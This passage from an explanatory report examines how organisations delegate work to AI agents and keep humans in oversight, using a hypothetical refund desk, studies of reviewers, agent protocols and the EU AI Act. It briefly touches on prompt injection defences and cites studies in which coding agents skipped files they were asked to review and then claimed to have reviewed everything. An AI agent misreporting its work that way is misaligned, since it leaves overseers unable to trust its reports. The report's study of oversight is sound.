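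Agents can stay within their permissions and still spread a misunderstanding. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. It argues that for current AI systems this zone includes almost anything that does not trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. Suppose a supervisor asks the refund agent to clear the backlog of damaged-jacket claims, meaning that it should settle them. The refund agent tells a second agent to close every case older than two weeks, and the second agent tells the courier's agent to cancel the related inspections. Each instruction looks harmless and falls within someone's authority, but customers lose their claims and the evidence for them.

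Under the framework, agents question ambiguous requests or ask a human. That helps only if an agent detects the ambiguity, and constant questions would cancel much of the time saved. Supervision from the top is also difficult, because the refund agent may have no agreement with the courier's agent and no view of its work. The framework therefore has the logistics agent check the courier's work and sign a report, while the refund agent checks whether the logistics agent is fit to do this. Each agent would be accountable to the one above it for all the work below it. Because an agent in the middle could overstate how well its subcontractor performed, the framework also calls for an outside body to certify that agent's monitoring.

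### Recording who holds authority

A written limit does not restrain software unless a system enforces it. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that authority has to match in five places: people's roles and informal influence, the firm's business vocabulary, its written procedures, its code and permissions, and the effects outside the firm. At the refund desk, for example, the handbook might let clerks approve up to £200, while the payment system allows £500 and everyone in practice asks one experienced colleague about anything over £100. Clerks can work with this mismatch for years, but software given a clerk's login could approve refunds of up to £500.

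Shariff's record of each authority lists who may act, what they may do, what they may do it to, in which context and with what justification. A sixth entry scores how far the documented arrangement differs from practice. Shariff, an independent researcher, describes the scoring method as untested and has yet to run a planned pilot. Even without the score, comparing the handbook with the system's permissions is an easy first step.

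A record of authority is useful only if people can tell which agent holds it. Törnberg's concern is that an operator can replace an agent overnight, and a digital key may not reveal this because it shows who controls the key, not which model is running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. If an operator earned a good reputation with one model and then secretly substituted another, the change in behaviour should expose the swap. The proposal is supported by formal proofs that depend on stated assumptions. An honest model update would presumably change the fingerprint too, so a retailer would have to decide whether the old permissions still apply. Holmström would have managers approve them again.

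Permissions also need a way to end early. The DeepMind framework proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's credentials, and any it has passed on, when its behaviour becomes suspicious. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes withdrawing an agent's authority to act for someone from shutting the agent down, since different parties may hold the two powers. For example, a retailer can withdraw permission from a supplier's agent while the supplier keeps it running. The payment system should therefore check that the agent's permission is still valid before each payment, whatever the agent has been told.

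*SentinelAgent* (2026) gives this job to a separate service, designed for US federal agencies, that contains no large language model. The service signs each delegation, checks every request against the permissions granted, and cancels permissions down the chain. The paper calls it immune to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads) because it never treats text as instructions. That claim seems too strong for the check on whether a request fits the original intent. This check uses a language-inference model, which could misjudge a cleverly worded request even without following any instructions in it.

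### What is in use and what researchers have tested

Developers can already build on several published protocols, but these cover only parts of a handover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* reviewed four of them as they stood in early 2026:

| Protocol | What it provides | What the review found missing |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | A standard connection between models and tools | Fine-grained limits on how an agent uses a tool |
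| A2A | A way for agents to find one another and exchange tasks | Proof that a task marked complete is complete |
| AP2 | Signed mandates that let an agent spend up to a limit | Checks on the work, staged payment and a way to reclaim money |
| UCP | A common language for shopping, with proof of payment authorisation | Support for tasks that are not purchases |

Spending mandates are the most immediately useful to a refund desk because they cap the loss even when nobody can judge the work. The framework includes illustrative additions to the protocols, such as a token that gives an agent read-only access to one folder. *AESP* (2026) turns more of the framework into a payment protocol, with eight fixed policy checks and a queue for human review. It also proposes experiments to test the protocol.

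Existing tests mostly measure how agents perform individual tasks. Among the tests Li and colleagues list, τ-bench checks whether agents follow business rules and behave consistently over repeated runs, AppWorld checks for unintended changes to other data, and AgentDojo exposes agents to hidden malicious instructions. Li and colleagues propose DelegateEval, which would assess a service over time, including whether an agent keeps earlier promises as new work arrives. DelegateEval still lacks a complete dataset, a working test environment and a common scoring method, and nobody has yet tried it across different models.

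*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) comes closer to testing the terms themselves, using a simulated robot. The software builds the robot's instructions and its scoring from the same formal clauses, so the robot never fails on a condition it wasn't given. The evaluator traces the first violation to a clause and to the party responsible. This method suits payments better than replies to customers, because a programmer can write the conditions for a payment as formulas. None of these tests compares organisations that write down their terms with organisations that don't, which is the comparison a manager would most want to see.

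### Agents inside a customer's account

The retailer also has to deal with agents that customers send, such as software that files a refund claim through a customer's account. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) narrowly defines a customer's right to use such an agent. The agent acts in her name and can do only what her account already allows. She can revoke the delegation, and the right covers only how she uses the account.

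Zhang and Xu's economic model compares three ways of deciding which agents a platform admits. If the platform can veto agents, it can protect its systems, but users and developers invest too little because the platform may shut them out later. If users decide, this underinvestment shrinks, but developers may neglect risks to the platform or other people. Zhang and Xu favour certification, under which a platform must admit agents that meet standards for security, consent and record-keeping and may refuse the rest. Their simulations use illustrative values and do not estimate the effects in any real market. The result also depends on who sets the standard, since a platform that wrote its own could make it impossible to meet.

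The risks also vary by setting. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping, where an agent mainly saves its user time, with messaging, where an agent in one person's account can read messages from people who never agreed to it. They take the messaging example from the dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao.

US courts have so far approached the question through a law against computer hacking. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser whose assistant shops in customers' Amazon accounts. A judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) explains that the order never took effect because of the appeal. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order on 4 August. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court found that the customer,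 not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the customer's own browser made the connection. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

This ruling falls well short of a right to delegate. The court did not consider whether the agent was safe, and it could rule differently if an AI company's servers connected to the site directly. Amazon may still restrict agents through its terms of service, and other legal claims remain open. Motives are also hard to separate, since Amazon cites security, while Perplexity, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, says that Amazon objects to agents because they do not look at advertisements. For now, a US retailer that wants to control claims filed by customers' agents has to rely mainly on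 its contract with the customer and on technical controls.

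## Human review and its limits

Organisations set many limits on AI systems that require difficult cases to go to a person. A supervisor reviews payments above a cap, a clerk handles ambiguous claims, and a manager approves each increase in the system's autonomy. These safeguards work only if the person notices wrong decisions and changes them.

### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (rested and sober, for instance) and intend to do the job properly.

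A clerk who reviews refused refund claims needs the power to reverse a refusal, not just comment on it. She needs the photograph and the courier's scan as well as the software's summary, which may leave out the detail that shows the refusal is wrong. She also needs enough experience to tell a tear from ordinary wear, and enough time to look. Her manager can easily discourage her from overruling the software by counting the cases she clears per hour and asking her to justify only her reversals, because upholding every refusal then becomes the sensible way to keep her job.

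Time was short in the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark badly, or concentrating on borderline marks. Some preferred the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are not necessarily the ones with mistakes. The workshops collected ideas for better interfaces and did not measure how many errors people caught.

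### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Reviewers who have all of this can still miss errors, for at least two reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Another is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from having to approve a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Automation bias can affect a clerk on her first case of the day. The screen shows "refuse: damage consistent with wear", so she looks for signs of wear in the photograph and finds some. Approval fatigue does not depend on trust in the software. A clerk who thinks the software is poor may still approve her 280th request without reading it, because the previous 279 were fine and she has 20 left.

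A retailer can distinguish bias from fatigue by planting claims with known mistakes. If clerks miss as many planted mistakes at nine in the morning as at five in the afternoon, but catch them when the screen hides the software's answer, the problem is bias. If they miss more as the day goes on, the problem is fatigue. The retailer can reduce bias by making clerks record their own view before they see the software's, although this uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. To reduce fatigue, it has to send them fewer claims, since telling tired clerks to be more careful fixes neither problem.

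Better software can make both problems worse. When errors become rarer, reviewers have more reason to trust the software and go longer without an approval causing trouble. This is consistent with Athey and colleagues' model of authority, in which people put in less effort when they can rely on the AI.

### What studies of reviewers have found

Governments required human review of algorithms well before they had good evidence that it worked. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can point to the human in charge, who may then take the blame. Green wanted agencies to show that a proposed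 form of oversight works before they rely on it.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments to compare people working with an AI system against whichever did better alone, the people or the system. On average the combination did worse than the better of the two, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23), though it did better than people alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as human review does.

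The most likely explanation is that people who are less accurate than a system overrule it when it is right. Reviewers can therefore add mistakes as well as remove them. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems much simpler than current agents. An average over many laboratory tasks is also weak evidence about any particular workplace.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident about work that contained silent defects, which are faults that produce no error message. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

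In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers oversaw their agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agents work, and the researchers suspect this was because the developers had split the work into small tasks that agents finished quickly, so the finding may not hold for longer tasks.

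The developers took four shortcuts when they reviewed results. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. A company's records would show that a human had checked all that code, but he could not have recognised a subtle mistake in it.

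Rejecting an agent's work also creates more reviewing. Several developers felt they had to reread all the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts while fixing the one they had complained about. A reviewer with a long queue therefore has a reason to let small faults pass.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Some look sensible. For example, developers relaxed their checks on prototypes and tightened them on code that other systems depended on. But interviews cannot measure how many defects got through, so they cannot establish which shortcuts are safe.

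### Review capacity at the refund desk

Review capacity is the number of AI decisions that an organisation's people can check properly in a given time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the refund software now makes 10,000 decisions a week, 5 per cent of them wrong, and that a proper check takes three minutes. Checking every decision would take 500 hours a week, and if clerks caught 60 per cent of the 500 errors, 200 would remain.

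Now suppose the retailer can rank claims by risk, and the riskiest 20 per cent contain 70 per cent of the errors. Clerks check only those 2,000 claims, which takes 100 hours. Errors are more common there, and the clerks are fresher, so they catch 80 per cent of the 350 errors, or 280. That leaves 220 errors, including 70 the clerks missed and 150 in claims nobody checked.

Full review therefore takes another 400 hours to remove another 20 errors. If a clerk costs £20 an hour, the retailer pays £400 for each additional error removed, which makes sense only if a typical error costs more than that.

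Even this comparison overstates the benefit of full review, because it assumes that clerks never overturn a correct decision. If they reverse 2 per cent of the correct decisions they check, full review creates 190 new errors (2 per cent of 9,500) and leaves 390 in total. Checking only the riskiest fifth creates 33 (2 per cent of 1,650) and leaves 253, so it is then more accurate as well as cheaper.

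All of this depends on how well the ranking predicts errors. If the riskiest fifth held only 40 per cent of the errors, clerks would catch 160 and leave 340. If the ranking were no better than chance, that fifth would hold 20 per cent of the errors, and clerks would leave 420.

Then the volume doubles to 20,000 decisions and the retailer hires nobody. Leaving wrongful reversals aside, the results are:

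| Design | Clerk hours | Errors left at 10,000 decisions | Errors left at 20,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything, or as much as time allows | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Check the riskiest claims | 100 | 220 | 640 |

In the first row, clerks can check only half of the decisions. They still catch 300 errors, so 500 more errors reach customers. In the second row, they can check only the riskiest tenth. If that tenth holds 45 per cent of the 1,000 errors, they catch 360. Doubling the volume has roughly tripled the number of errors that reach customers, although the software is no worse.

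The clerks might instead try to check all 20,000 decisions in 90 seconds each. If that cuts their catch rate from 60 to 40 per cent, 600 errors remain rather than 700, and the retailer can still report that a human checks every decision. Risk-based review would be a better use of the same 500 hours. Checking the riskiest fifth of the decisions takes only 200 of those hours and leaves 440 errors.

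### How much review a reliability target needs

Risk-based review needs a way to rank cases, and one option is the AI system's stated confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. Answers with confidence above a threshold were accepted, and the rest went to human review.

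The reliability of such an arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of answers that stand without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the data supported the target with 95 per cent confidence.

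OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy when they worked alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To meet a reliability target of 76 per cent, however, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent of cases to a human, about a third more than Sonnet 5's 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its low-confidence answers contained more of its mistakes. By the formula, the answers that stood without review were right about 84 per cent of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78 per cent for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a buyer who compares only accuracy scores would miss such differences in human work.

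No clinician reviewed any of these cases, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90 per cent of the time. By their calculation, Sonnet 5's arrangement would still pass if reviewers got 68 per cent of cases right, while GPT-5.4's would need about 81 per cent. A hospital whose reviewers got 75 per cent right could therefore use only Sonnet 5's arrangement.

A target of 76 per cent is also very modest, since both systems came close to it without review. At 85 per cent, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to a human, which leaves little reason to use the system. No system could meet a target above 90 per cent, because the human reviewers were assumed to be no better than that. The exact gap between two systems at a single target is also unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, which left few places to set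 a threshold, and it met the target only by sending every case to review.

Organisations already limit the autonomy of the agents they run. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 systems in use or on trial between July and October 2025. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68 per cent said their agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their system, 74 per cent relied on people to check its output. This includes checks during development as well as in use, so it is not the share of agents' actions that people approve. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and the survey is now a year old.

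### When corrections hide the software's mistakes

How often the desk gets claims right is the wrong measure for deciding whether to reduce review, though a manager will probably look at it. Azevedo (2026) explains in *Minimal Oversight* that after people have corrected an AI system's output, the accuracy of that output reflects their work as well as the system's. In his example, an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors. The corrected output is right 90 per cent of the time, so the agent looks 35 per cent better than it is, an effect Azevedo calls "masking".

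At the refund desk, full review reduces the error rate from the software's 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose an update then raises the software's error rate to 8 per cent, while the clerks become more alert and catch 75 per cent of the errors. The desk's error rate is still 2 per cent. A manager who sees steady accuracy of 98 per cent and decides to stop the checks will get 800 errors a week instead of the 200 or so she expected.

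To avoid this, the retailer has to record the software's original decisions and judge the software on those. Counting corrections is not enough, because if clerks catch only 300 of 500 errors, the software appears to have a 3 per cent error rate when the true rate is 5 per cent. Having two experienced people slowly check a small random sample of decisions gives a better estimate.

Azevedo also derives the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a quality target:

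share reviewed ≥ (target − accuracy alone) ÷ (error rate alone × catch rate)

If an agent is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 65 per cent of the errors in the outputs they review, they must review at least 85 per cent of outputs to reach 80 per cent accuracy. At the refund desk, the software is right 95 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, so reaching 97 per cent accuracy means reviewing two-thirds of decisions. Reaching 99 per cent would require reviewing 133 per cent of them, so the desk would need better software or better reviewers, not more staff.

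The formula assumes that errors are as common in the reviewed cases as in the others. Ranking cases by risk improves on it, and this is how the desk reached 97.8 per cent by checking a fifth of its claims. Azevedo's advice on what to delegate is less convincing. His model gives an agent the most work on tasks it gets right about three-quarters of the time, and less on tasks it almost never gets wrong. This allocation follows from how he chose to measure the cost of oversight, and few managers would want to copy it. His evidence consists of mathematical proofs, simulations with synthetic data and one reconstructed workflow that he calls "semi-real".

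### Five ways to organise review

| Design | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A few serious, irreversible actions | Requests outnumber what people can read, or the approver sees only the last step |
| Check a random sample | Measuring the error rate | Errors are rare and very costly |
| Escalate by risk | Large volumes with recognisable danger signs | The system is confidently wrong, or fraudsters learn what avoids a check |
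| Audit afterwards | Small, reversible actions | Harm is permanent, or the people it affects never complain |
| Let a second AI check first | Errors that leave evidence the first system did not use | Both systems share the same blind spot |

A person who approves each action reviews the last step, but the mistake may have happened much earlier. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred in the first fifth of the run and became visible only long afterwards. A supervisor who approves a £45 payment sees that the amount, customer and card match, but not that the software opened the wrong order at the start.

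Sampling removes few errors. A random sample of 500 from 10,000 decisions contains about 25 errors, and clerks working at their usual pace would catch only 15 of them. But if experienced people check the sample slowly and find nearly all 25, they can estimate that the overall error rate is probably between 3 and 7 per cent. The desk needs that estimate before it can set any other kind of review. Sampling is little use against rare disasters, because a fault that affects one claim in 5,000 has about a one in ten chance of appearing in the sample.

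When only risky cases are escalated, nobody reviews the ones that score as safe, so errors among them can go unnoticed. Pan and colleagues found a remedy among the organisations they interviewed. An AI judge scored each output and sent the doubtful ones to experts, who also checked a random sample of the rest. If the experts begin to find errors in that sample, the organisation knows that its criteria for risk are out of date.

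Audits depend on someone noticing that there is something to audit. The refund desk's accounts will show a payment that should not have gone out, but not an honest customer who accepted a wrong refusal and took her business elsewhere. An auditor therefore has to sample refusals as well as payments.

When there are too few human reviewers, a second AI system can read all 10,000 decisions. But it often works from the same information as the first, and then it tends to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine language models did.

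Checking systems also misreport what they have checked. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Smyth and others in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the skipped files. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit error from a faulty tool in 91 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. A tired human is also likely to miss plausible wrong values.

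A second system is still worth having if it looks at different evidence. In 72 per cent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. They conclude that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence could have caught most of the failures. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so we cannot tell from it how often such a judge would raise false alarms. The refund desk could try this by giving the second model the courier's record and the customer's history instead of the photograph. It should also withhold the second model's verdict from the clerks until they have formed their own. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues trusted a result more when two agents agreed on it, whether or not the agents had independent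 grounds.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that mark exams, select job applicants or assess people's credit, as well as safety components in products such as machinery. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

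The people in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

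These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, but not ordinary shop refunds. Article 14 could therefore cover the software an EU retailer uses to assign customers to clerks on this basis, but not the software it uses to refuse refunds.

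Article 14 covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, knowledge and the power to intervene, but does less to secure the other two, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. It sets no minimum time per case, no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires only that reviewers be aware of automation bias, which does not ensure that they resist it. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the duty to conflict with the shortcuts that developers now take. To show that its oversight is effective, as Green proposed, a company could keep the results of its tests with planted errors, because a log of approvals would look the same whether or not anyone had read the cases.

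## New roles, lost skills and the training of experts

Clerks usually learn to spot a wrongly refused refund by settling claims themselves. A retailer that gives those claims to software depends more on its clerks' judgement, but it also removes the work that builds that judgement, both for current clerks and for their replacements.

### What remains of the job

Suppose the clerk used to settle 200 claims a week and software now settles most of them. She spends her time specifying goals (writing down what counts as "reasonable wear"), handling exceptions such as the torn jacket, judging results, and answering for them when the finance director asks about a bad week. She did all this before, but between routine claims, so the retailer never had to hire or train for it separately.

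Security analysts at the company eSentire mostly kept judgement for themselves when given GPT-4. In a ten-month trial with Australia's science agency, 45 analysts asked it more than 3,000 questions, mainly to interpret technical data, edit text or analyse malicious code. Only 4 per cent of the questions asked for a recommendation, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and people may ask a stronger one for recommendations more often.

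Firms have been slower to decide who is responsible for the results. ITPro also reports a 2025 survey of 2,025 American and British office workers by Asana, which sells work-management software. A third did not know whom to contact when an AI problem arose.

### Research work at two AI companies

AI companies give agents a large share of their own research, and two of them have published figures. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, a role closer to that of a trusted junior than to that of a project head. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research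 and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research and which findings to pursue, and they have the final say on expanding, halting or releasing a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure measures running time, and an agent's day may not achieve what a person's does. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

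Both companies measured their own results, Anthropic by using its own models to rate the tasks and OpenAI by using an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded. METR, an independent research organisation, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that people remained in control and used it mainly as an assistant.

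Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help others go faster.

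Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is hard to compare with the 1.9 figure, because the staff were imagining work without any AI, whereas Anthropic already used AI before October 2025. Such estimates are also unreliable. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

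### Why faster tasks need not mean more finished work

Software development offers better evidence on how much individual speed adds to output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

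| Measure of activity | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If C is the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1, and the two have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), output is

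Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising code (C) to 2.8 while human effort (H) stays at 1 increases output by 24 per cent. Unlimited code would increase it by only 26 per cent. Raising C to 2.8 and doubling H would increase output by 127 per cent.

Because the developers chose when to adopt the tools, matching may not remove every difference between them and the comparison group. Releases may also contain more than they used to, so counting them could understate the gain. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but their total use in the first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet.

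Human review also became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A refund desk would have a similar problem if its software drafted replies in seconds but the warehouse still took five days to inspect a parcel. Speeding up the inspections would help the retailer more than drafting replies even faster.

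### How many people or agents one manager can supervise

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report to her. In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers solve routine problems and pass the exceptions up to someone more knowledgeable. Her span then depends on how much of her time each worker's exceptions take:

span = hours available ÷ (exceptions per worker × hours per exception)

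Suppose a refund manager has 30 hours a week for exceptions, and each clerk brings her 20 a week that take nine minutes on average. She can supervise ten clerks. If software resolves half of the exceptions, it will probably take the easier half. If those took four minutes each and the rest take 14, each clerk still needs 140 minutes of her time a week. She could then supervise about 13 clerks, compared with 20 if the remaining exceptions still averaged nine minutes.

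Agents make a headcount even less informative. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. One person could read all 50 at half an hour each, but she would not be managing 30,000 agents. The researchers who assigned the work would still have to judge it, and her safety checks would depend on software having picked the right 50 transcripts.

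Firms have announced reorganisations of management more often than researchers have measured them. Gallup's surveys found that the average American manager's team grew from about 11 people in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but firms were also cutting managers to save money, so AI may have had little to do with the increase. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating AI's effect by comparing open-source developers just above and below the cut-off for free access to an AI coding tool. Developers with access did about 12 per cent more coding and 25 per cent less project management. However, open-source projects have few salaried managers, so this is weak evidence about middle management in companies.

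OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, presumably because agents answered the questions faster, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Such sessions also let senior specialists see what juniors misunderstand, as do middle managers' conversations about exceptions. A firm that drops these sessions or conversations because software now handles scheduling and progress reports may lose some of its teaching without noticing.

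### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including the hardest, to the operator. The operator must also take over when the automation fails. But skills fade without use, and an operator who has only been watching knows less about the plant's current state than one who has been running it.

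Bainbridge noticed that this problem can stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and they rely on what they learned then, but their successors never had that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

A clerk deciding a refund has more time than a chemical plant operator, who may have only minutes to prevent an explosion. The clerk can spend an hour on a torn jacket and ask a colleague. Automation may even give experienced clerks more practice at disputed claims, since they now see little else. The main losses are in the training of newcomers, who never see the hundreds of ordinary jackets that would teach them what wear looks like, and in skills that all clerks need only when the software breaks down.

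### Measured losses and gains

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so extensive training did not protect them. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

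In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Participants who had asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had simply taken its code. The experiment was short and did not measure what people remembered weeks later.

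Customer support provides contrary evidence. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support staff as their employer introduced software that suggested replies. Productivity rose by about 15 per cent on average, and by much more among newer staff. During outages, staff who had used the software still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests they had learned from it.

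Even world-class experts can learn from a machine. Gonzalez describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar strategic ideas from the chess system AlphaZero and set them as puzzles for four current or former world champions, all of whom improved. But the researchers designed those puzzles to teach, and few workplace systems have that purpose.

These results are compatible, because the support staff still wrote to customers and saw good replies as they worked, and the chess players had to solve the puzzles themselves. The programmers who learned least had left the reasoning to the assistant. A retailer should therefore expect clerks to learn more from software that helps them settle claims than from software that settles claims and sends them the results, although no study has compared the two over several years.

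### Fewer first jobs

A firm may also give junior work to AI before anyone can learn from it. Junior staff often start with tasks that follow written rules and are easy to check, which are also the easiest to give to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this effect in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month.

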